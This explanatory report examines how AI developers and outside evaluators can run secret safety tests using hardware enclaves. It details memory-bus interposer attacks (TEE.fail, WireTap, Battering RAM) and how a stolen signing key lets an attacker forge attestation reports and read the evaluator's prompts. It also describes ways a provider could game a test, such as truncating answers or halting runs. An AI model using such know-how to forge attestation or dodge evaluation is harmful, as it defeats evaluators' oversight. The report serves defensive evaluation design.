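WireTap, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, three attacks published in 2025, use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a server's memory modules and their slots. When server processors encrypt memory, the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An attacker who watches the connection can't decrypt this ciphertext but can recognise repeated values, and in WireTap and TEE.fail the attacker uses the repetition to work out secrets. Battering RAM makes several addresses refer to one physical location in memory and exploits the overlap.

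| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | KU Leuven, Birmingham | Georgia Tech, Purdue | Georgia Tech, Purdue |
| Type of memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 (newer) |
| Cost of equipment | Under €50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Reported time | Not given | Under 45 minutes | About 15 minutes |
| Processors | Intel 3rd-generation Xeon, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel 3rd-generation Xeon | Intel 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6, AMD Zen 5 |
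| What the attacker gains | Protected data | Intel signing key | Intel signing key; software keys from AMD enclaves |

The costs are low. In *Poster: TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for equipment of this kind, but they built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron. KU Leuven says that Intel and AMD had issued software fixes for an earlier attack by the team behind Battering RAM, but that Battering RAM shows the underlying hardware is still exposed.

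TEE.fail matters most for evaluations, because it affects the TDX processors that hosts now pair with confidential GPUs. Chuang and colleagues took a signing key from an Intel machine whose status was "UpToDate", the best result Intel's verification gives. On AMD's Zen 5, they extracted signing keys from ordinary encryption software running inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD had added a feature that hides ciphertext from the host's software but not from a device on the memory bus.

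Those software keys resemble the private key that an evaluation program creates in its enclave. An attacker with a copy of that key could mount the relay attack and read the prompts, even without the chip's signing key.

Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that physical attacks with an interposer are outside Intel's threat model. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no fix for the same reason. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that updates cannot change how its current processors encrypt memory. Intel's older SGX for personal computers did not have this weakness, but it could protect only 512 MB of memory. The server version used weaker encryption so that it could protect up to 1 TB.

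### Why a stolen signing key is worse

An attacker who reads one machine's memory learns the secrets of the evaluations that run there. With a chip's signing key, an attacker can impersonate an enclave to anyone who accepts reports from that chip, even without access to the machine that the evaluator thinks it is using.

A forged report can satisfy all six conditions of the acceptance rule. Its signature is valid, and its certificates lead to the chip maker. The attacker fills in the agreed measurement, a recent firmware version and a setting that marks debugging as off, then adds the verifier's fresh nonce and the hash of the attacker's own public key. The evaluator encrypts its 1,200 prompts with that key, and the attacker decrypts them on an ordinary server.

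Chuang and colleagues ran a web interface for a language model without any TEE protection, and it still passed the checks for NVIDIA's confidential computing. Once they could forge the processor's report, they presented a genuine GPU report from a different computer as their own, without having to break the GPU. The processor's attestation is supposed to prevent this mismatch, so a false processor report also undermines the GPU's evidence.

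Intel's chips are more exposed than AMD's to key theft from the memory bus, because Intel's signing keys pass through main memory, as Sakurai explains. AMD keeps its keys in the secure processor. But Shen and Qin used only software to extract the secret behind those keys from AMD's Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. Their attack requires control of the host and the ability to replace its firmware.

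Their result defeats AMD's one-way derivation of signing keys, because anyone with the original secret can derive the key for every firmware version. A Milan machine running old, vulnerable firmware can therefore produce a report that lists the newest version. AMD published a security notice about the first step of the attack in May 2026. It told the researchers that no action seemed necessary for the second step, because an attacker must first complete the first, which exploits a vulnerability disclosed in 2021. Verifiers still can't treat the firmware version in a Milan report as good evidence of the firmware that is running.

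A stolen key also casts doubt on scores, because whoever holds it could sign a certificate for a safety test that never took place. Once the theft is discovered, nobody can tell genuine reports signed with that key from forged ones by the signature. A public log helps somewhat because entries made before the theft remain credible, but only if someone knows when the theft happened.

Revoking the certificate for a stolen key stops further misuse. Intel runs a service that supplies verifiers with certificates, revocation lists and firmware version information. But before Intel can revoke a certificate, someone has to find out which chip's key was stolen, and a careful thief will produce reports that look normal. Sakurai adds that the manufacturer may take time to act on a warning. A verifier using an old copy of the revocation list will keep accepting the key even after Intel revokes its certificate.

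An owner can sometimes return a machine to service after its secrets are stolen. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Intel's factory reset gives the machine a new identity, so parties that require a current ownership certificate will reject forgeries made under the old one. Shen and Qin extracted a secret that AMD burns permanently into the chip, so the safest response to its theft is probably to stop using that chip for attestation.

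### What a break exposes in an evaluation

The table shows what an attacker with full access to the enclave's memory could obtain in each arrangement, and what the parties can do afterwards. A stolen signing key leads to the same losses if the parties send their secrets to a fake enclave.

| Secret | Weights inside | Key inside | After a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Exposed | Not in the enclave | Nobody can recall a copy |
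| Decryption key for the weights | Exposed | None | Cancelling it is useless if the thief has the encrypted file |
| API key | None | Exposed | The provider cancels it |
| Test questions | Exposed | Exposed to the host; the provider sees them anyway | The evaluator retires them |
| Marking guide | Exposed | Exposed | The evaluator rewrites it |
| Model's answers | Exposed | Exposed | Nobody can recall a copy |

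A host that stores the encrypted weights needs only the decryption key to read them, so an attacker doesn't have to copy all 744 GB out of memory. The equipment for TEE.fail could observe only one of the server's memory channels at a time, which would make it awkward for copying the weights, but it suits short secrets such as this key.

A stolen API key does limited harm because the provider's servers can refuse it at any time. If the provider in the invented example caps requests at 1,300 and the evaluation needs 1,205, a thief could make about 95 requests before the evaluation's own requests started to fail, which would alert the provider. Cancelling the key would not recall answers the thief had already received, and even a few answers from a model without safety training could be harmful.

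A thief can use decrypted weights or questions without contacting anyone, so their owner cannot revoke access. The evaluator can write new questions, and it can limit its loss by using only part of its collection in each test. With a collection the size of the full AILuminate benchmark, a test of 1,200 prompts would put about 5% of the questions at risk. The provider cannot divide its weights this way, and even if it trains a better model, the thief will still have the old one.

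### Guards, threat models and updates

The usual reply to the physical attacks is that large data centres are well guarded. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* agrees that a stranger could hardly get past armed guards and biometric locks to attach a device to a chosen server. But according to the post, TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes, so the guarantee depends on trusting the employees who are allowed in. The post also argues that governments are a less visible threat. In 2023 the United States issued more than 11,000 national security letters, which demand records from a company and forbid it to tell the customer. The post suggests that such a letter could obtain almost anything. That seems too strong, since ordering a company to tamper with its own machines goes well beyond demanding records.

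Data-centre security protects well against memory theft if the host is independent of both the model provider and the evaluator. But when the host is also the model provider, its employees control access to the evaluator's questions. Data-centre security also can't stop an attacker from extracting a signing key from a server at home.

Intel and AMD reply that they never promised protection from physical attacks. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) confirms that threat models for confidential computing have always excluded such attacks. The exclusion is reasonable for a company that rents servers from a cloud it mostly trusts and wants protection from intruders and careless administrators. But an evaluator may not trust its host that much. The exclusion means that the manufacturers won't fix these attacks, and it doesn't make them any harder to carry out. Chuang and colleagues conclude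 that users must make sure they trust their cloud.

Dionna Glaze, who worked on firmware transparency at Google before moving to Apple, goes further. In remarks quoted by the Ritual employee, she calls it a bad idea to treat the host as an enemy at all. She sees the purpose of confidential computing as making it too difficult technically for anyone to compel a cloud company to disclose its customers' data. On that view, the enclave is one more obstacle for a host that already has commercial and legal reasons to behave well. Her view describes current hardware better than the claim that the host cannot read the data.

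Firmware updates are a stronger defense against software attacks such as Fabricked, and the acceptance rule can enforce them by requiring a minimum version. This works only once a fix exists. For example, an evaluator who rented an EPYC server in early October 2026 would still have been waiting for part of AMD's fixes for Mior and Skyfall. In that situation, the parties could postpone the test or use another type of processor.

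Requiring a minimum firmware version doesn't help when the chip's secret can be stolen, as on Milan processors. A verifier can recognise Milan's certificates by their intermediate key and reject them all, so a careful policy should list acceptable processor families as well as firmware versions. Firmware version requirements can't rule out the TEE.fail attack, because Chuang and colleagues carried it out on a fully updated machine.

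A short run gives an attacker less time to prepare and less data to collect. This best protects an API key, which can expire the same evening. It does little to protect questions or weights, because an attacker needs to read them only once. The test in the invented example takes about 25 minutes on a GPU without inspection tools, which is longer than TEE.fail reportedly takes, and an attacker could also use a signing key stolen months earlier. The parties could make preparation harder by choosing the host, or the particular server, shortly before the test.

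### Proving whose machine it is

If a forged report can come from anywhere, the parties need evidence that the chip belongs to someone they trust. In Sakurai's TEE Anchor, the owner's certificate provides that evidence. It should still do so when an attacker has stolen a signing key, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to the chip it came from. A forged report from an attacker's own server carries that server's identity, which the trusted organisation has never certified. The organisation can also revoke a certificate itself, without waiting for the manufacturer.

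Intel is still working on a standard form for its ownership statements. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a draft standard from July 2026, defines one that a verifier can check without trusting the attestation service. The Ritual employee wrote that the tools for POE were not yet available, but Sakurai wrote in September 2026 that Intel supplies them with its attestation software. The two accounts may differ because they were written at different times. Hosts still have to adopt the scheme. The forum post reports finding no such statement from Google for ordinary TDX machines, although the tokens from Google's Confidential Space can serve a similar purpose.

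Other proposals depend less on the owner's word. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) describes Data Center Execution Assurance, which uses security chips. Sakurai objects that these chips have vulnerabilities too, and that a check takes 300 to 550 milliseconds. The vulnerabilities are the more serious problem for a single evaluation, since the delay hardly matters there. The Proof of Cloud Alliance sends people to confirm which hardware a host controls, and its members vote on each addition to a shared register. According to the forum post, only this human inspection is in operation so far, and it doesn't scale well.

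Chuang and colleagues suggest that users list the individual processors they accept. An evaluation can do this more easily than a public network because it needs to scale much less. The evaluator and the provider could ask an independent host for the identifier of one server, have someone they both trust inspect the server, and write the identifier into the manifest. They would then reject any report from another chip, including a forged one with a valid signature. The host would have to reserve that server and agree not to move the virtual machine, which is a modest request for a test lasting a few hours.

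A certificate can show that a server belongs to a reputable host, but not that an employee has not tampered with it. If an employee extracts the key of a listed server, reports forged with that key will carry the identifier that the parties expect. The Proof of Cloud Alliance plans continuous monitoring, but had not introduced it when the forum post appeared. For now, the parties could send an observer to watch the server during the test, although this costs more and covers only the time the observer is there.

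## What each party must still trust

Even if the chip works perfectly, each party still depends on other people's software, services and honesty. The "trusted computing base" is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. The parties must also trust people, such as the reviewers who approve the code and the administrator who can edit a key-release policy.

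### The model provider

The table shows what a model provider relies on, what it could lose, and whether it would notice.

| The provider trusts that | Loss with weights inside | Loss with a key inside | Could it find out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chip makers guard their signing keys and add no back door | Weights | API key | Only if the maker or outside researchers reveal it |
| The firmware has no usable flaw | Weights | API key | Perhaps later, from a security notice |
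| The host does not tamper with the machine | Weights | API key | Rarely, unless someone inspects the server |
| The verifier checks reports properly | Weights, sent to a false enclave | API key, sent to a false enclave | Yes, if it kept the raw report, but not if someone forged the report with a stolen key |
| The key-release administrator leaves the policy alone | Weights | API key | From the service's log, if the administrator cannot alter it |
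| The evaluation code does not leak | Whatever fits through the output limit | API key, if the code can read it | By reading the code again |
| The reviewers are competent and honest | Same as for the code | Same as for the code | By paying for a second review |

In the key-inside arrangement, the provider can also notice theft of the key from the request count on its own servers, whoever is at fault. It can't detect stolen weights this way. This is probably a better reason for providers to prefer the key-inside arrangement than any difference in the likelihood of theft.

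Every provider has to trust the chip maker to some extent. Trask and colleagues accept this for the closed firmware at the lowest level, since providers already rely on the same company to sign the attestation reports. They add that this firmware is identical for every customer, so a host cannot use it to target one victim. However, a flaw in the shared firmware still exposes every customer.

The key-release administrator is easier to control. NVIDIA lists a compromised administrator among the risks that confidential computing does not cover. In NVIDIA's division of duties, whoever runs the key-release service has no administrative access to the host or the virtual machine by default. A provider can go further and run the service itself, so that it has to trust only its own staff with key release.

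OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, has proposed the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard that would lock a model's weights to approved hardware. But its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of reports from real chips (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*), so a provider can't yet treat the standard as a tested safeguard.

### The evaluator

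When the model weights are inside the trusted execution environment, the evaluator relies on the same chips, firmware, host and verifier, and risks exposing its prompts and marking guide. It must also trust that the provider's model-serving code does not leak the prompts and that the provider loads the model it intends to sell.

The evaluator is unlikely to discover a theft of its prompts. It might become suspicious if the provider's next model did far better on the old prompts than on new ones of equal difficulty. By then the old prompts would be useless, and the evaluator would still not know whether they had leaked from the enclave or from its own office.

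If the enclave holds a key but not the model, the evaluator must trust the provider not to keep the prompts and to answer with the right model. A security failure in the hardware or the host would also expose the evaluator's marking guide.

In both arrangements, the evaluator depends on others to let the test finish. The host can always switch the machine off, and so can whoever started the enclave. In the key-inside arrangement, the provider can read the answers as its model produces them, so it could stop responding when a test was going badly and blame a technical fault. The evaluator would at least know that the run had failed and could insist on publishing the number of failed runs.

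### Someone who sees only the published result

A reader of the twelve published scores has no secret at stake but could be misled about the model. If the parties publish only the scores, the reader has to trust both of them completely. If they also publish the attestation report, the manifest and the source code, the reader can check that the agreed program produced those scores, as long as the chip's signing key is safe. The reader still has to rely on the evaluator or an independent reviewer to judge the secret prompts.

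The enclave protects the evaluator and the provider from each other, but it doesn't stop them from cooperating to mislead the public. They could agree on an easy test and get a valid certificate for it. An evaluator that depends on the provider for income or future access might go easy on it even without a secret agreement. Bucknall and colleagues note that evaluators have very little bargaining power while external testing is voluntary, because a provider that dislikes the terms can walk away.

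The provider can also influence which tests take place. According to Beers and Toner, in every deployment of OpenMined's software up to early 2025, the model's owner could approve or refuse each question. Readers therefore saw only the results of tests the owner had allowed. Beers and Toner suggest legislation that would require companies to accept important research projects they might prefer to refuse. Attestation can't solve this problem, because a refused test produces no report.

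### When the provider is also the host

In the Gemini pilot, Google was the model provider, the host and the verifier. AVERI and the Singapore institute were therefore hiding their prompts from the company that controlled almost everything except the Intel and NVIDIA chips.

Trask and colleagues base their general argument on a separation of roles. They write that breaking an enclave's guarantees would require the cloud company and the chip maker to collude, so a user who thinks collusion unlikely can be confident in the enclave. That seems too optimistic after the attacks of 2025 and 2026, several of which a host could carry out without the chip maker's help. The argument is weaker still when the host is the party the evaluator wants to keep out.

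The paper acknowledges that Google's part in checking the attestation "increases the trust placed" in the company, and mentions plans to revisit this. It doesn't discuss the implications of the model's owner also having physical control of the machine.

Users of Google's Private AI Compute must still trust Google as a company, according to a security review that Google commissioned from NCC Group. The product sends requests from a phone to AI models in Google's data centres, using enclaves for the servers along the way. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, the published summary of the review (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), reports strong protection against a rogue employee but concludes that outsiders could still get users' data if Google "as a whole organization" decided to allow it. For example, Google could make the central system that approves genuine servers also approve an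 altered one that copied the data. The review took 100 person-days and did not cover the AMD-based confidential computing platform underneath.

The same distinction seems right for the Gemini pilot, although Google depended on Intel and NVIDIA there, whereas in Private AI Compute it also designed the chip that runs the model. If Google had deliberately copied AVERI's prompts, it would have risked a scandal to obtain some test questions. An evaluator that mainly fears accidents could reasonably accept this arrangement, but one with classified questions about weapons probably should not.

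A party that holds two roles can also create a risk that neither role creates alone. In the pilot, Google ran its model-serving code on its own machine, and some of that code was closed to inspection. Harmful code on someone else's machine would have needed a way to send the prompts to Google, but here it could in principle have leaked them to the host through its pattern of memory use, which a host can observe even when it can't read the data. There is no evidence that anyone did this, but blocking network access would not have prevented it.

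An evaluator should know about the software's ties to Google. The technical report lists its first author, Andrew Trask, under both Google and OpenMined, and OpenMined thanks Google for early funding of PySyft. These ties are less concerning than the closed code and the attestation service, because PySyft is open source and an evaluator can have someone else review it.

### What a separate host or verifier would change

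Using an independent verifier is the easier change. If the evaluator checks the chip maker's signed report with its own software, Google can no longer pass off an ordinary server as an enclave by issuing a false token. But Google would still have physical access to the machine, so it could watch the memory traffic or attach a device to the machine.

Moving the test to a separate host deals with that risk for the evaluator. The model provider's employees can't open a server in another company's data centre, and nobody at the host is there to receive signals from the provider's closed code. However, the provider must send its weights to that company, which may sell competing models. This new risk to the provider helps explain why Google would rather test its model on Google Cloud. A smaller host with no models of its own might suit both sides, if its data centre were secure enough.

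The new host would also have to accept some risk. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* points out that a host can't assume a customer's program is harmless, since it may try to break out of its virtual machine. The host can't inspect a program inside an enclave, so it may want extra isolation before it accepts tests of a model's hacking ability.

An evaluator testing a Google model could ask for an independent verifier first and reserve the separate host for its most sensitive prompts. Changing the verifier takes little effort and doesn't require the provider to move anything.

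### Contracts without logging

The simplest substitute for an enclave is a contract in which the provider promises not to store the prompts. It works for a model of any size, slows nothing down and requires no new software. The evaluator can sue if the provider breaks the promise, but must first discover the breach. Bucknall and colleagues suggested that cryptography might one day prove that an API's operator isn't logging a test, but knew of no work towards this.

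The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models under agreements with companies. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with fewer safeguards or none. That month it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which also allow testing in classified environments. These evaluations are good evidence that serious testing is possible without an enclave. But a government agency has more influence over a company than a small non-profit does, and CAISI's success doesn't show that the companies didn't keep its prompts.

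*Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both faced public disputes in 2026 over what their systems had seen and retained from customers. Cohere, a competitor, says that its enclave service hides customers' data even from Cohere. It also plans to publish its full serving software so that independent auditors can confirm that the software doesn't log or export anything. If Cohere does this, evaluators could check much of what they would otherwise have to take on trust from a contract.

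### Evaluators inside the company

Another option is for the evaluator's staff to work inside the AI company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded third-party evaluators in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to this and that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same.

An embedded evaluator could learn things that no enclave can show, such as how a company decides to release a model or what its engineers think of a warning sign. The evaluator could also look at training runs and follow up on surprises, which is hard to do through a fixed program that outputs twelve numbers, and might be able to confirm that the tested model is the one the company sells.

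Embedded evaluators would find it hard to keep a test secret from the company, because they would normally use its computers and their prompts would pass through its systems. Working with its staff every day could also make them less independent, and the company has to trust them not to share or use what they learn outside their work there.

The two methods seem to work better together than as alternatives. An embedded evaluator could confirm that the hash in a manifest belongs to the model the company is about to release, while a different organisation runs its secret questions in an enclave. That organisation would not need to show its questions to the embedded evaluator.

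### Computing on data nobody can read

Secure multi-party computation and homomorphic encryption could hide the prompts and weights without relying on a chip maker's enclave. In multi-party computation, each party splits its secret into random-looking shares. For example, a party could share the number 7 by giving 30 to one computer and 77 to another, since they add up to 107, which is 7 modulo 100. Neither share alone reveals anything about the 7. The computers can add shared numbers without exchanging messages, but multiplication requires messages, and some of a language model's other operations require many rounds of them.

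With homomorphic encryption, the evaluator could send the provider encrypted prompts. The provider would run the model on the encrypted text and return an encrypted answer that only the evaluator could decrypt. The weights would stay on the provider's servers, as in the key-inside arrangement, but the provider couldn't read the prompts.

Both methods are far too slow for the largest models. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) reviewed 62 systems in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*. The largest ordinary model run with full protection had 13 billion parameters, a record set in 2024. One system ran a 16.4-billion-parameter model that uses only part of its network for each token, and another reached 70 billion by encrypting only part of the computation. The table gives the paper's figures for producing a single token, with projections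 for a 70-billion-parameter model.

| Method | System | 7 to 13 billion parameters, published | 70 billion, projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two computing parties and a dealer that supplies random keys | SIGMA | 23–38 s | About 115 s |
| Three computing parties | PUMA | 164 s | About 27 min |
| Two parties, mixing both methods | BumbleBee | 832 s | About 2.3 h |
| Homomorphic encryption, one query | NEXUS | About 28 min | About 4 h |
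| Homomorphic encryption, average over 32 queries at once | NEXUS | 52 s | About 7.6 min |

An ordinary GPU server running a 70-billion-parameter model takes tens of milliseconds per token. SIGMA's time is the shortest, but it excludes preparation. For a model of that size, the dealer would have to supply about 1.4 terabytes of keys, which take around 20 minutes to send over a fast local network. The parties would then exchange another 58 gigabytes for each token.

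The figures are hard to compare. Das and colleagues could directly compare only one of 1,891 possible pairs of systems. Even for one system, BumbleBee, their table lists nearly 14 minutes per token, while *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* gives about 8 minutes with a 7-billion-parameter model. Either figure represents a far greater slowdown than the less than 7% that the latter paper quotes for enclaves.

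Homomorphic encryption has recently become faster on small models. *Cachemir* (2026) reports 1.61 minutes per token for Llama-3-8B on a GPU. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes running all 32 layers of the same model on one H100 with a 128-token input. The software is public, so evaluators can start to experiment with it.

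At *Cachemir*'s speed, the invented example's 1,200 answers of up to 256 tokens would take about eleven months to generate, compared with 25 minutes on an ordinary GPU server. If the test were multiple-choice, each answer could be a single token, and generating all 1,200 would take about 32 hours, plus the time to process the encrypted questions. An evaluator with a short multiple-choice test and a small model could therefore consider homomorphic encryption now.

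Most of the systems Das and colleagues describe assume that everyone follows the protocol and at most tries to learn from what they see. Protecting against a party that cheats adds overhead, and three-party systems fail if the wrong parties share their data. Hiding the prompts doesn't prove that the provider used the right model.

### Proving which model answered

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. To use one, an AI model's provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that binds it to specific weights without disclosing them. The provider then runs the model on a prompt and returns the answer with a proof that those weights produced it. The evaluator can check the proof without having the weights.

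The provider still sees the prompts, because it has to run the model on them. In the key-inside arrangement, the proof would therefore establish only which model answered.

The time needed to produce such proofs has fallen quickly. An earlier system, zkLLM, needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, according to *DiFR* (2025). Solberg's *Sable* (November 2026) proves a 4,096-token request to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for about 6.4 cents. Proving still takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. Proving all 1,200 answers in the example would take about 31 hours and cost about $77, even if each answer required as much work as a full 4,096-token request.

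Sable is not zero-knowledge, so its proofs reveal a little about the model. Solberg estimates that closed weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, or roughly seventeen tests of 1,200 prompts each. He therefore recommends Sable for open-weight models.

Solberg also describes FlashProve, an Anthropic system that does hide the weights. It has proved answers from a version of Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters but uses about 16 billion for each token. On one H100 it handles about 111 tokens per second, in windows of 1,024 tokens, so 1,200 windows would take about three hours. By default, each proof checks only one token. An optional setting checks a whole stored reply by a looser standard, but a reply that someone has cut short still passes. In a safety test, a provider could therefore cut an answer off just before it became harmful.

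Both systems replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, because ordinary rounding errors vary between machines and a proof needs an exact result. This changes the model slightly. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 chose the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Its versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU. For the proof to apply to the product, the provider would have to sell the whole-number version too.

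In *FlashProve-Next* (2026), Song tries to avoid this by proving answers from a provider's normal software, including its hidden instructions and random sampling. Song, an independent researcher, reports a GPU proof for a 0.6-billion-parameter model in about 450 seconds, but has not finished the argument that this version keeps secret information hidden. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that needs less computation and checks only a path through the network. The evaluator can verify a proof in about 12 milliseconds, but each proof includes some of the model's weights, which a provider with a secret model is unlikely to accept.

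| Method | Are the prompts hidden from the provider? | Are the weights hidden from the evaluator? | Can the evaluator tell which model answered? | Model size so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-logging contract | Only by promise | Yes | No | Any |
| Embedded evaluator | Usually not | Depends on the access agreed | Possibly, by inspection | Any |
| Enclave with weights inside | Yes, if the hardware and host are sound | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, if the report covers the weights | About 744 billion |
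| Enclave with a key inside | No | Yes | No | Any |
| Multi-party computation | Yes, if the parties keep to the rules | Yes, on the same condition | Not by itself | 13 billion |
| Homomorphic encryption | Yes | Yes | Not by itself | About 8 billion |
| Proof of inference | No | With FlashProve, but not fully with Sable | Yes | About 400 billion |

When the test and a large model must both stay secret, only an enclave with the weights inside can currently protect both sides by technical means at a tolerable speed. If the provider insists on the key-inside arrangement, a proof of inference could be a useful addition, as long as the evaluator is willing to show the provider the prompts.

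### Who vouches for the reference values

All the enclave arrangements depend on reference values, the measurements that someone has decided belong to good software. A company that publishes the values for its own software, as Google did in the Gemini pilot, is not an independent judge of it.

NIST might help create such a system. *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (NIST, 2026) announced a research agreement on 27 March, under which CAISI and OpenMined will study how to evaluate AI systems while the model, the data or the benchmark stays confidential. They will use PySyft and OpenMined's later software. NIST expects the research to inform voluntary standards, best practices and advice on measuring AI systems, for example their effect on workers' productivity.

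The announcement doesn't mention enclaves, attestation or reference values, and gives no timetable. CAISI and OpenMined do not appear to have published any results under the agreement yet. The agreement may eventually lead to rules on who approves an evaluation image, how quickly they must withdraw a faulty one, and what a manifest must contain, but this is only a hope for now.

In August 2026, OPAQUE (2026) announced TRACE, an open format for evidence of which software ran and which policies applied, developed with AMD, Intel and others and contributed to the Linux Foundation. With a common format, evaluators would not have to learn a different one for every cloud. They would still have to decide whose reference values to trust, and several of the companies behind TRACE sell the products that the evidence describes.

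CAISI would be a natural choice to vouch for reference values, but it also evaluates models itself. A provider might hesitate to send its weights to an enclave that only the evaluator had approved, and a foreign institute might not want to depend on a US agency. It would be safer for several organisations to publish measurements of the same software, so that the provider and the evaluator could each choose which organisation to trust.
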